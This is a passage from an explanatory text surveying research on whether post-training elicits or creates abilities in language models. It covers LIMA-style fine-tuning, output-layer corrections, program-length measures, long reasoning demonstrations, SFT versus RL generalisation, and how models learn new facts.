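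Their boundary moves with the computation budget, so two researchers with different budgets could classify the same result differently. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) helps with this by testing, as a second measurement, whether the model can carry out each step of a solution when given the steps separately. In Qu's experiments with small models and artificial tasks, some models could do every step reliably but learned nothing from RL, because they never produced a complete solution for RL to reward. After a modest number of supervised examples showed them how to combine the steps, RL improved them a great deal. It seems odd to call those examples superficial, even though the models could already do every step.

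The hypothesis's corollary that a few examples are enough to reach peak performance could be false even if every skill comes from pretraining. Raghavendra and colleagues found that accuracy on tasks such as mathematics keeps improving well after style has stopped changing. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that the extra examples only bring out latent skill more reliably. That may be right, but it would still mean that a few examples are not enough for peak performance.

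*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that training just 13 parameters, or 26 bytes, brought a Qwen2.5 model of about eight billion parameters to 91% on GSM8K. This worked only with RL. SFT needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same score. A likely reason is that SFT trains the model to predict the exact wording of somebody else's solutions, which takes more parameters than learning to solve problems in its own words. The choice of model also matters, because Qwen2.5 base models already answer mathematics questions readily without fine-tuning, so perhaps little needed to change.

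The number of parameters trained is separate from the number of training examples, and neither directly measures how much a model has learned. Full fine-tuning on LIMA's thousand examples can change all 65 billion weights, and a researcher could train only 13 parameters on any number of problems.

### Lambert's elicitation view

Lambert, who worked on the post-training of Olmo 3 and its predecessors, accepts much of the hypothesis but thinks the lesson drawn from it was wrong. In his own account, the elicitation view, post-training extracts and amplifies valuable behaviour already in the base model. He compares the base model to the new chassis and engine that a Formula 1 team starts the year with, and post-training to the team's work on aerodynamics and other systems during the season. The best teams, he says, gain more during the season than from one chassis to the next. As an example,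 Lambert gives OLMoE, a small open model whose average score on a set of benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 when its developers revised the post-training and left most of the pretraining unchanged.

In *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an essay on the site Interconnects, he calls the superficial alignment hypothesis another name for this theory, but he has two objections to it. First, a few thousand examples can change a model substantially and raise its scores on chat benchmarks, but the gains don't always carry over to harder tasks, which is why Meta wouldn't train its own chat models on LIMA's dataset alone. Second, he objects to the word "superficial", because long reasoning looks like a style but changes what a model can do. After RL on some mathematics problems, a base model can learn to write out long chains of reasoning, and its scores then rise on a range of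 reasoning tests.

Lambert agrees with Zhou and colleagues that most of a model's ability comes from pretraining, but he thinks eliciting that ability can be slow and expensive, and can account for most of the improvement that users notice.

Lambert also considers the rival view that post-training teaches specific skills. He cites OpenMathInstruct-2, a dataset that kept improving mathematics performance up to about 14 million examples. He answers that most of the gain came early in training, and that RL on a few thousand problems later did much better than millions of supervised examples. He takes the RL result as the strongest evidence for elicitation, since a few thousand problems scored right or wrong supply very little mathematics. He accepts that post-training can teach new skills, but thinks it is usually safer to assume that the model encountered them in pretraining.

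That assumption makes the elicitation view difficult to refute. Pretraining sets contain trillions of tokens, so almost any skill could have appeared in them. To test the view, researchers would need a base model whose pretraining data they can search, or an artificial task like Qu's that can't have appeared in the pretraining data.

Lambert has since narrowed his claim. In the November 2026 edition of his book, he expects the elicitation view to end up correct only for lighter post-training, such as specialising an existing model. His reason is the growth of RL. The RL run for DeepSeek-R1 took about 147,000 GPU-hours, around 5% of the pretraining total. By 2026, a single experiment on scaling RL can take between 10,000 and 100,000 GPU-hours. More compute doesn't prove that a model is learning something new, because it could also go into a more thorough search for what is already there. But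 it does make it harder to argue that post-training needs little compute because it adds little to the model.

### Retraining only the output layer

Chen and colleagues tried to make the hypothesis precise by fixing which part of the model may change. A language model passes the text so far through a stack of layers, which combine information from different tokens into a list of numbers $h$. A final matrix $W$, the output layer, then turns $h$ into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Chen and colleagues froze everything except this matrix and trained a correction $\Delta W$, so that the scores became

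$$(W + \Delta W)\,h$$

They count anything a model can gain this way as superficial. The frozen layers alone relate tokens to one another, and the correction can only change which word the model picks given the result. For instance, the model can learn to open with "To find" where the base model would have started a heading.

They gave the base model and the developer's chat version the same text and trained the correction $\Delta W$ to bring the base model's probabilities close to the chat model's. They avoided ordinary fine-tuning on outside data because it might have added knowledge that the chat model didn't have. The training questions came from GSM8K, ToxiGen and AdvBench (two sets of toxic and harmful prompts), and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. They tested on separate questions from the same four sets.

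| Model | GSM8K accuracy | ToxiGen toxicity score | AdvBench responses with the worst harm score | TruthfulQA, true and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3.7% | 0.77 | 66% | 34% |
| with new output layer | 14.0% | 0.00 | 0% | 66% |
| chat version | 23.0% | 0.00 | 0% | 68% |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.6% | 0.85 | 80% | 23% |
| with new output layer | 22.6% | 0.00 | 0% | 55% |
| chat version | 32.4% | 0.00 | 0% | 71% |

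The new output layer accounts for all of the improvement on the toxic and harmful prompts. In mathematics it recovers 53% of the chat version's advantage for the smaller model and 62% for the larger. The share is lower for newer models, at about a quarter for Mistral-7B and 38% for the Qwen model.

In one GSM8K problem, a customer buys three dozen doughnuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 and six dozen cheesecakes at $55. The base model adds the three prices and answers $203. With the new output layer, it works in steps and gets the correct subtotals, $204, $160 and $330, but adds them up to $894. The chat model gets the correct total, $694. In a second problem, somebody runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model with the new output layer writes an orderly solution that overlooks "three times a week". In both cases the new output layer produced a sensible layout,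 which fixed some of the mistakes but not all.

The position of the changes fits this account. The new output layer made the base model's probabilities almost identical to the chat model's over roughly the first ten tokens of a response, but a gap remained later in the response. Lin and colleagues had also found the largest differences between base models and assistants at the start of a response.

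Chen and colleagues then trained a similar correction that works on the model's token scores, so they could transfer it between models. A correction learned from the 7B chat model raised Llama-2-7B to 11.1% on GSM8K and Llama-2-13B to 16.8%. Since both models got the same correction, the larger model's higher score must come from what it learned in pretraining. This is some of the better evidence for elicitation because it measures accuracy directly. The transferred correction also repaired most of the damage from the safety attack, cutting the share of worst-scoring responses from 96% to 8%.

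The safety results need more cautious interpretation. AdvBench contains only harmful requests, and they resemble one another, so a model could score perfectly by learning what such requests look like and how a refusal begins. It could get the same score even if it also refused harmless questions on similar subjects or helped with harmful requests in an unfamiliar form. The experiment therefore supports only the claim that refusing obviously harmful requests is superficial, not that safe behaviour in general is.

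It is also debatable whether the output layer should mark the boundary between superficial and deep changes. In Llama-2-7B, that layer has about 131 million parameters, roughly ten million times as many as Morris and colleagues trained. Yet a tiny change to an earlier layer would count as deep under this definition, however little it added. Vergara-Browne and colleagues similarly see no reason why only knowledge that a single linear layer can read out should count as superficial.

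### The length of the shortest program

Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose a different measure, which ignores where a change happens and counts how much information it takes. They define a task $T$ as a range of possible inputs, the probability of each, and a rule for scoring answers. For GSM8K, the inputs are word problems and an answer scores 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. A program's score on the task is its average over the inputs. The complexity of the task at a target score $\delta$ is then the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the target:

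$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}$$

A program that solves 90% of word problems from scratch would have to be very long, because it would need to contain the rules of English and arithmetic and a good deal about everyday life. The second definition lets the program use the weights $\theta$ of a language model for free:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

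Here $P_\theta$ is the program with access to the model. The difference $C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ is the amount of information the model contains about the task. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that for many tasks of practical interest, $C(T_\delta)$ is high but $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ is low.

In practice the programs are Python scripts with a file of data attached, and standard software libraries don't count towards a program's length. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built one type of program for each of the three views. A data program stores training examples and fine-tunes the model on them when it runs. A parametric program stores the trained weights of an adapter such as LoRA. An inference-control program stores a prompt.

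Programs of the first and third types use the model to compress their text. A token to which the model gives probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is the training loss in bits instead of nats. The response about Canberra, with its loss of 5.57 nats, would take about eight bits. Text that the model could nearly have written on its own therefore adds very little to a program's length, which comes mainly from text to which the model gives low probability.

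Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, and two versions of Olmo 3, with 7 and 32 billion. For most experiments they used each model as it was before mid-training, so it should have seen less instruction data than a finished base model. Without adaptation, the three models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%. The script alone takes 2,832 bits in a data program and 3,704 in a prompt program, so at most about 1,500 bits gave the model any information about the task. Results for translation were similar. A program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B's English-to-French score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations.

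So little information can't teach a model arithmetic, which makes this much stronger evidence than LIMA's win rates that the skill was already in the model. It is weaker evidence about facts, because a new fact takes few bits. The unknown capital in the earlier example, at a probability of 0.0001, would take about 13 bits, so 1,500 bits could hold around a hundred new names. A short program can therefore add a small amount of knowledge.

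The different views describe different parts of the same curve. Prompts did best among the shortest programs, though their gains were modest. Stored examples did best at medium lengths, and adapters at the greatest lengths. Comparing program lengths also explains why counting parameters can mislead. The compression method BitDelta stores a fine-tuned model's changes at about one bit per parameter, but for SmolLM3 that is still three billion bits, while the entire GSM8K training set used in the experiments takes up about 30 million.

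Comparing models at different stages of training separates what pretraining and post-training contribute. The best program for an untrained Olmo3-7B with random weights reached 1.1% on GSM8K, and the best for the pretrained model reached 67.6%. The pretrained model needed a program of about five million bits to reach that score, while the post-trained model gained little from programs longer than 10,000 bits. On IFEval, the test of checkable format instructions, the pretrained model needed about 25 million bits for its best score, and the post-trained model again gained little past 10,000. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes a high score possible and post-training makes it easy to reach. But post-training also raised the best score SmolLM3 could reach on GSM8K, from 58.4% to 82.8%. The view that post-training only makes existing ability easier to reach doesn't obviously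 explain that gain.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that the post-training data could explain part of the drop in program length. Post-training for both SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 included training material for GSM8K and IFEval, so the post-trained models had, in effect, already received some of the information that the longer programs supplied to the pretrained ones.

No general procedure can compute the length of the shortest program, so every figure is also only an upper bound, the length of the shortest program anyone has found. Since a 4,358-bit program reaches 72.2%, the complexity at that score is at most 4,358 bits. Pretrained Olmo3-7B may need fewer than the five million bits given for it, because a shorter program may exist that nobody has tried. There is no good way to estimate $C(T_\delta)$ without a language model, so the claim that GSM8K is a complex task to begin with is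 an assumption, though a very plausible one.

The definition also sets no threshold for how short a program must be, or how high its score, before adaptation counts as superficial. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use this to answer critics such as Raghavendra and Lambert, arguing that a model may need very little information to do well and much more to do as well as it can. Olmo3-32B reached 72.2% with a program of 4,358 bits and 78.4% with one of about 1.2 million bits, roughly 275 times as long. Much longer programs barely improved on that. Without an agreed threshold, a defender of the hypothesis can correctly cite the first result and a critic the second.

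## Skills such as mathematics and coding

Skills take more data than style does. A model's accuracy in mathematics or coding keeps rising with more data long after its responses have the right format. How much data it needs depends largely on the starting model. In 2025, some strong models made large gains in competition mathematics from about a thousand worked solutions. This suggests that SFT mostly elicits skill the model already has, though gains that take hundreds of thousands of examples are weaker evidence for that.

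### Accuracy after the format has settled

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) found that accuracy on four tasks kept improving with more fine-tuning examples. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples and tested them on new problems. The tasks were GSM8K word problems, coding, instructions with checkable requirements, and multi-hop questions, which take more than one step to answer. For example, to say which government post the star of the film *Kiss and Tell* later held, a model first has to work out that the star was Shirley Temple.

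GPT-4o then sorted the Llama-3 models' wrong answers in mathematics and multi-hop questions by type of error. The GSM8K training solutions break each problem into sub-questions, answer them in turn, and give the final number after four hash marks. The models learned this format from 100 examples, and more examples improved their formatting little. Reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as the training set grew to its full size of about 7,500 examples.

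Raghavendra and colleagues also point out that, for Llama-3-8B in mathematics, the total number of mistakes correlates more closely with reasoning errors ($r^2$ = 0.98) than with format errors (0.93). This adds little, because both correlations are high and each comes from only four versions of the model. The fact that the two kinds of error stop falling at different points is better evidence.

Another experiment used one copy of Llama-3-8B fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 general examples and other copies fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of a single task. GPT-4o compared their responses using LIMA's judging prompt.

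| Test | Training data | Accuracy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | LIMA | 14.7% | 84.4% |
| GSM8K | Mathematics | 46.5% | 0.24% |
| Multi-hop questions | LIMA | 21% | 20% |
| Multi-hop questions | Multi-hop questions | 36% | 57% |

In mathematics, the judge nearly always preferred the less accurate model, even though it got 85% of the answers wrong. GSM8K solutions are terse and oddly laid out, so they probably looked poor next to a chatty explanation. On the multi-hop questions, the judge preferred the more accurate model, so win rates aren't always misleading.

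These results don't settle whether the 1,000 mathematics examples created a skill or elicited an existing one. Raghavendra and colleagues tested every model without worked examples in the prompt, so a good prompt might have brought out part of the same ability without fine-tuning. They did rule out that the gains came from models having seen the test problems before, because accuracy on GSM1k, a separate set of similar problems, rose with training data in much the same way.

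### The power law

Raghavendra and colleagues found that accuracy roughly follows a power law,

$$P = a\,D^{1/b}$$

where $P$ is accuracy in per cent, $D$ is the number of training examples, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each model and task. For Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, $a$ is 19.47 and $b$ is 7.66. With 1,000 examples the formula gives 48%, close to the 46.5% they measured.

Under this law, doubling the data multiplies accuracy by $2^{1/b}$, however much data there was to begin with. With $b = 5$ the factor is 1.15, so a model at 40% would go to 46%. Doubling the accuracy would take $2^5 = 32$ times as much data. The steepest curve they found had $b$ of about 5, and most were flatter.

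| Model and task | $b$ | Effect of doubling the data | Data needed to double accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 4.97 | × 1.15 | 31 times as much |
| Llama-2-7B, coding | 7.11 | × 1.10 | about 140 times |
| Llama-3-8B, mathematics | 7.66 | × 1.09 | about 200 times |
| Llama-3-8B, coding | 23.43 | × 1.03 | about 11 million times |

A better base model can help more than a lot of extra data. On the fitted curves for coding, Llama-2-7B rises from about 8% to 14% as the number of examples grows from 100 to 10,000, while Llama-3-8B scores 33% with 100. In mathematics, Llama-3-70B scores about 53% with 100 examples, higher than Llama-3-8B with 1,000.

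The law can only hold over a limited range. Llama-3-8B's curve for mathematics would pass 100% at about 280,000 examples, and the formula gives an accuracy of zero at zero examples, although base models solve some problems. Each curve also has only a handful of points, so another slowly rising curve might fit equally well. The safer conclusion is that each extra example adds less than the one before, but accuracy was still rising at the largest sizes tested.

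### About a thousand long solutions

In early 2025, several groups got much larger gains from much smaller training sets. Their examples were solutions like those written by reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before answering, check their work and go back when an approach fails.

Three papers from 2025 fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and tested it on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students. *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues) used 817 examples, *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues) used 1,000, and *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues) used about 17,000.

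| Study | Training examples | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | 817 | 16.5% | 57.1% |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 1,000 | 26.7% | 50.0% |
| Li and colleagues | 17,000 | 16.7% | 56.7% |

The competition has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. The three groups' starting scores for the same model differed by as much as three problems. Small differences between the rows therefore mean little, but gains of 23 to 41 points are far too large to be noise.

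Ye and colleagues started with tens of millions of problems and discarded those that existing models could solve easily. They then collected solutions from people and models, and kept those that were well organised and included frequent checks of their steps. A model trained on their 817 examples scored higher than the same model trained on an open collection of 114,000 reasoning examples, which scored 50.2%. Training the model on 100,000 solutions from another collection, NuminaMath, lowered its score to 6.5%, well below where it started. Ye and colleagues blame the uneven quality of those solutions. SFT trains a model to reproduce its examples, including ones worse than what the model would have written itself.

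They conclude that a few good demonstrations are enough to bring out complex reasoning if pretraining has already supplied the knowledge. Muennighoff and colleagues explain their own result the same way and compare this explanation to the superficial alignment hypothesis.

Their 1,000 examples came from a pool of about 59,000, all with reasoning written by a Gemini model. They selected examples for quality, difficulty and variety. This selection mattered, since training on 1,000 random examples from the pool gave only 36.7% on AIME. Training on the whole pool gave 53.3%, but the 95% confidence interval for this result relative to the selected set ran from 13 points worse to 20 points better. So the experiment can't rule out a substantial benefit from the other 58,000 examples.

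Some of the improvement needed no further training. When the fine-tuned model was about to stop reasoning, Muennighoff and colleagues sometimes added the word "Wait" instead of letting it stop, so it continued and often corrected a mistake. This raised its AIME score from 50.0% to 56.7%.

These sets are larger than "a thousand examples" makes them sound. LIMA's examples averaged about 750 tokens, but Ye and colleagues allowed up to 16,384 tokens in each of theirs. Their starting model had also already been post-trained, so their 817 examples were added to an unknown but probably large number of others.

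### What the solutions have to get right

Li and colleagues tested which parts of a long solution a model learns from. They took 4,618 correct solutions written by a reasoning model, damaged them in various ways, and trained a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version. The table gives average accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Training solutions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 56.7% |
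| Correct and undamaged | 66.3% |
| Different solutions, all with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| Reasoning keywords such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All reasoning steps deleted, final explanation kept | 49.5% |

Training on solutions with wrong answers lowered the score by only 3.2 points, but shuffling the steps removed the entire gain from training. Li and colleagues conclude that the content of the solutions hardly matters compared with their structure.

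The result for fully random digits shows that this conclusion is too strong. The training loss probably explains the sharp drop. If 70% of digits are random, the correct digit still appears about 37% of the time and each of the other nine about 7% of the time, so the loss still favours the correct digit. If every digit is random, training teaches the model to write random numbers, and the model loses skill it had before. Similarly, a solution with a wrong final answer can contain many sound steps. The training data can contain errors, but correct content must be more common than any particular error.

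Even so, it's hard to see how a model could learn much new mathematics from solutions that all end in the wrong answer. The fact that training on them lowers performance only slightly is therefore good evidence for elicitation. Muennighoff and colleagues also trained on many wrong solutions, since only 53.6% of their 1,000 were correct by their own grading.

One of the damaged sets shows particularly clearly that a model can pick up the style of careful reasoning without reasoning any better. After training on solutions with two thirds of the reasoning steps deleted, the model used words such as "wait" 45 times as often as before and wrote nine times as much, but its average accuracy was 53.5%, slightly lower than before.

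### Larger sets and stronger starting models

In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) built very large training sets instead. They ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to choose questions and solutions, then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1.2 million examples, of which 850,000 were mathematics, 250,000 coding and 100,000 science. The table shows scores for this model and for models trained on their earlier sets. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems, and AIME 2025 is the following year's competition.

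| Training examples | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| 17,000 | 12.7% | 27.4% |
| 114,000 | 25.3% | 38.8% |
| About 1 million | 38.7% | 56.3% |
| 1.2 million | 53.3% | 64.5% |

The data improved in quality as well as quantity, and quality must account for most of the last step, where the set barely grew. But Guha and colleagues also varied the size of the set from 316 examples to 31,600 with the same recipe, and scores still rose with size. They found no benefit from filtering out wrong answers, which fits the results from damaged solutions.

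Skill in one subject didn't always carry over to another. When fine-tuned on 31,600 coding examples, the 7B model averaged 29.5% on coding benchmarks and 58.7% on mathematics. When fine-tuned on the same number of mathematics examples, it averaged 71.6% on mathematics but only 10.9% on coding.

The strength of the starting model explains much of the difference between the small-data and large-data results. The 817 examples were used to train a model with 32 billion parameters, and the 1.2 million to train one with 7 billion. Ye and colleagues also trained an older model of the same size, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on their 817 examples. It reached 10.0% on AIME 2024, against 57.1% for the newer model. The main known difference is that the newer model's pretraining data had more and better mathematics and code. The two models also went through different post-training, so the comparison doesn't isolate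 the effect of pretraining.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, come closer to isolating it. They took copies of OLMo-2-7B saved at different points in its pretraining and gave each the same RL on newly generated arithmetic word problems. After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, RL raised accuracy by an average of 0.4 points. After 3.9 trillion tokens, it raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points, from 2.5%. Two copies that both started at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs. SFT, used in place of RL, also became effective only as pretraining went on.

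Their results mean that models with similarly low scores before training can have very different amounts of usable ability. The results also make it risky to say how many examples a skill requires without naming the model.

The starting model can't be the whole explanation, because large sets help strong models as well. Muennighoff and colleagues list a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained with SFT alone on 800,000 examples, which scored 72.6% on AIME 2024. Their own model, trained on 1,000 examples, scored 50.0%. If a power law connected the two scores, each doubling of the data would multiply accuracy by about 1.04. This figure is rough because the solutions in the two sets came from different models. A thousand examples can produce most of the gain in a strong model, but none of these studies matched the larger set's results with so few.

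### Sampling a model many times

One way to tell elicitation from creation is to let the untrained model try each problem many times and see whether any attempt succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

Pass@$k$ is the average chance, over a set of problems, that a model solves a problem at least once in $k$ attempts. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will usually fail on a single attempt, but has an 81% chance of solving it at least once in 32. Fine-tuning that made the model solve that problem every time would be elicitation.

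Lucky guesses can make this test unreliable. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,000 times would have a 63% chance of getting the right answer at least once. When a model gets many attempts, researchers need to check its reasoning as well as its answer. Even many failed attempts can't prove that a model is unable to solve a problem.

In a related test, Muennighoff and colleagues sampled Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct up to 64 times on each problem and took the most common answer. This improved the score, but it stayed below that of the version fine-tuned on 1,000 examples. The gap doesn't show that fine-tuning taught a new skill, because the original model may have found right answers that lost the vote. Voting is a harder test than pass@$k$, since the right answer has to be the most common one. If 10 of 64 attempts are right but 20 agree on the same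 wrong answer, the model fails the vote despite solving the problem ten times. The fine-tuned model also writes much longer solutions, so it uses more computation in each attempt.

Mao and colleagues used a different test. They ran RL with rewards assigned at random, so training gave the model no information about which answers were right. Any improvement had to come from the model itself and from what the prompt revealed about the task. With a copy of OLMo-2-7B from early in mid-training, four of eight runs rose from 13.5% to between 59.0% and 77.5%. The model must already have been close to solving these problems.

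Random rewards are not a good way to train a model, since they lowered accuracy on average at other points in mid-training. They also did little for copies of the model from before mid-training, even though rewards for correct answers worked very well on those. So a model can be ready to learn a skill from feedback on its answers some time before it can improve with random rewards.

### Eight wrong sums

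If SFT mostly elicits skill, SFT before RL might only need to teach a format. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, tested this on the base model OLMo-2-1B. They applied different kinds of SFT, then the same RL on GSM8K, with rewards for correct answers. The scores below are pass@2, so a problem counts as solved if either of two attempts is right.

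| SFT before RL | Accuracy after RL |
|---|---|
| None | 35.00% |
| Correct GSM8K solutions | 60.71% |
| Eight correct sums | 60.93% |
| Eight incorrect sums | 69.30% |

Each example was a sum set out in three lines, with a question, one line of working and an answer. One of the incorrect examples gave the sum of 655 and 115 as 26. Eight such examples show a model where to put its working and its answer, but they can't teach it to solve word problems, or even to add.

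The eight-point gap between the set of eight false sums and the set of eight true ones is probably mostly chance. There is no obvious reason why false sums should work better, and the best set of true sums slightly beat the best set of false ones. All the sets of 16 to 256 sums, true or false, did better than the GSM8K solutions. Misra and colleagues suggest that thousands of full solutions limit the model to one way of working and leave RL less room to explore.

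They also trained the model on 360 damaged versions of the GSM8K solutions, each with realistic errors carried through to later steps. With SFT alone, average accuracy fell from 43.61% with no damaged solutions to 13.80% when every solution was damaged. After RL, it rose to about 60% in every case.

The drop before RL is much larger than the 3.2 points that Li and colleagues' model lost after training on wrong answers. Their model was 32 times as large and had already been through post-training. Their wrong solutions were also long, sincere attempts with many good steps, whereas a GSM8K solution has only a few steps, and one error can ruin most of them. A strong model can probably ignore bad arithmetic in its examples where a small base model can't.

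The gap between the rows of the table narrows when the models get more attempts at each problem. With 32 attempts, the model that had RL and no SFT solved 80.1% of the problems, and no other version beat it by more than ten points. So the eight sums mostly made the model reliable at problems it could already solve some of the time. Formatting may also explain part of the gap, because the grader accepted an answer only if it followed four hash marks, and the model without SFT produced badly formatted responses.

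Misra and colleagues acknowledge that they used one small model and one benchmark. The benchmark is also easy. On problems the model never solves before RL, the content of the SFT examples could matter a great deal, as it did in Qu's experiments with artificial tasks.

### Whether SFT memorises

Some researchers think skills learned through SFT generalize less well than skills learned through RL. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks and then tested it under changed rules. In the first task, the model had to combine the values of four playing cards into an equation that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, as the prompt explained. In the second task, the model navigated city streets, using compass directions such as "north" in training and relative directions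 such as "left" in the test.

Both methods used the same amount of computation and started from the same model, which had already been through some SFT. The table shows accuracy under the new rules.

| Task | Before | After RL | After further SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, shown as images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
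| Navigation, shown as images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

RL improved accuracy under rules the model had never trained on, although only slightly on the card task, while SFT reduced it every time. RL also improved accuracy, and SFT again reduced it, when Chu and colleagues kept the rules the same and changed the visual input. When the model was trained on black cards and tested on red ones, RL raised accuracy from 23.6% to 41.2% and SFT lowered it to 13.7%.

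"Memorises" is a misleading word for this, because Chu and colleagues define memorisation as producing near-exact copies of training examples, while their test measures whether a model adapts to a new rule. If every SFT example counts a king as 10, ignoring the rule stated in the prompt never raises the loss, so the model doesn't learn to use it. The navigation score of 1.3% is so low that the model probably kept answering with compass directions, which the new rule didn't allow, though it may still have identified the correct direction. Training on examples with several different rules might have prevented this failure to adapt.

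The small-data studies of reasoning had different results. Ye and colleagues present theirs as evidence against the view that SFT leads to memorisation. None of their 817 training problems was in Chinese, but the model's score on a 2024 Chinese high-school competition rose from 27.3% to 75.4%. Its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, rose from 48.0% to 66.7%.

The models of Guha and colleagues also did well on new problems. Their 7B model, trained only with SFT, scored 42.7% on a competition from February 2025, while two models of similar size that had been through RL scored 33.3% and 32.7%. The competition took place several months after the release of the model that Guha and colleagues started from, so their model couldn't have solved the problems by recalling old answers.

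These findings are compatible with those of Chu and colleagues. A Chinese algebra problem is new to the model, but it follows the same rules of algebra the model trained on. In the card game, the correct answer under the new rule contradicts every relevant training example. SFT can therefore teach or elicit a skill that works on new problems, even in another language, and still leave the model unable to adjust when an assumption behind all its examples changes.

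The choice of examples may also explain part of the difference between SFT and RL. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which studies models that handle images and text, accepts that RL generalises better and proposes narrowing the gap by filtering the SFT data.

Chu and colleagues don't recommend leaving SFT out. When they applied RL to the card game without SFT first, every run failed because the model gave long, rambling responses, and they couldn't extract an answer to reward. RL also couldn't restore accuracy under the new rule when too much SFT had tied the model to the old one. Misra and colleagues found that RL made up for much worse training data, but their final test used the same kind of problem that RL had rewarded. In the card game, RL only rewarded answers under the old rule, so a model that ignored the new rule lost no reward during training.

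## New facts and how they get into the weights

SFT can bring out a skill that a model already has, but a new fact, such as the result of an election held after pretraining ended, has to come from new data. Fine-tuning can teach the model that fact, though the model usually has to see it in many different wordings before it can do more than repeat it. If a document containing the fact is available, putting it in the prompt generally works better.

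### Four grades of knowing

Suppose we fine-tune a model on the invented sentence "Mirela Tosk designed the new opera house in Bergen". The model could learn this fact to any of four degrees, each with its own test.

| Grade | Test | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating | Complete "Mirela Tosk designed the new" | opera house in Bergen |
| Answering a reworded question | Which building is the work of the architect Mirela Tosk? | Bergen's opera house |
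| Answering in reverse | Who was the architect of Bergen's new opera house? | Mirela Tosk |
| Using the fact in an inference | In which country can I visit a building by Mirela Tosk? | Norway |

A model that trains on this one sentence until its loss is close to zero will pass the first test but may fail all the others. Training makes "opera house" very likely after the exact words "Mirela Tosk designed the new", but this prediction may depend on the whole phrase rather than the name, so the model may not answer a reworded question correctly. The reverse question requires the model to predict the name from the building, which it was never trained to do because the name came first in the training sentence. To answer the question about the country, the model has to recall Bergen without having written it down, then combine it with something it learned in pretraining.

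A model could reach a higher grade without reaching every lower one. For example, it could work out that Tosk has a building in Norway and still be unable to name the architect of the opera house.

### Why the wording has to vary

The clearest evidence on wording comes from models trained only on data that the researchers wrote. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They pretrained small models from scratch on six-sentence biographies of everyone, then fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people. They tested the models on the same questions about the other half, whose details had appeared only in the biographies.

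| Biographies of each person | Accuracy on the questions |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five, reworded, with the sentences in the same order | 41% |
| Five, with the same sentences in different orders | 70% |
| Five, reworded and reordered | 96.6% |

With one biography per person, the model could reproduce the text almost perfectly but could answer few questions about it. It did best on birth dates, at 33%, probably because the date always came straight after the name. A larger model trained on the biographies 1,350 times also failed.

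To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read a person's employer from the model's activations at different points in the biography. For the model trained on one biography per person, the classifier was right about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name. For the model trained on five varied biographies per person, it was right nearly every time, even before the text had given any details beyond the person's name. The first model had apparently learned which employer follows a particular combination of birth date, city, university and subject, so a question that gives only the name leaves out most of what it relies on. Varied biographies break up these sequences, leaving the name as the only cue that always works.

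This means SFT on questions and answers can't reliably teach a model to answer questions about facts it has memorised in one fixed wording. The result was better when Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the questions about half the people into pretraining instead of saving them for fine-tuning. The model then scored 86.6% on questions about the other half, even with only one biography per person.

Their models were tiny and trained only on biographies. A real base model has been trained on text that describes many people in many ways, which probably makes it better at storing a new person's details under that person's name. Allen-Zhu and Li found a similar effect in their data, where including several varied biographies of some people improved accuracy on people who had only one.

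### The reversal curse

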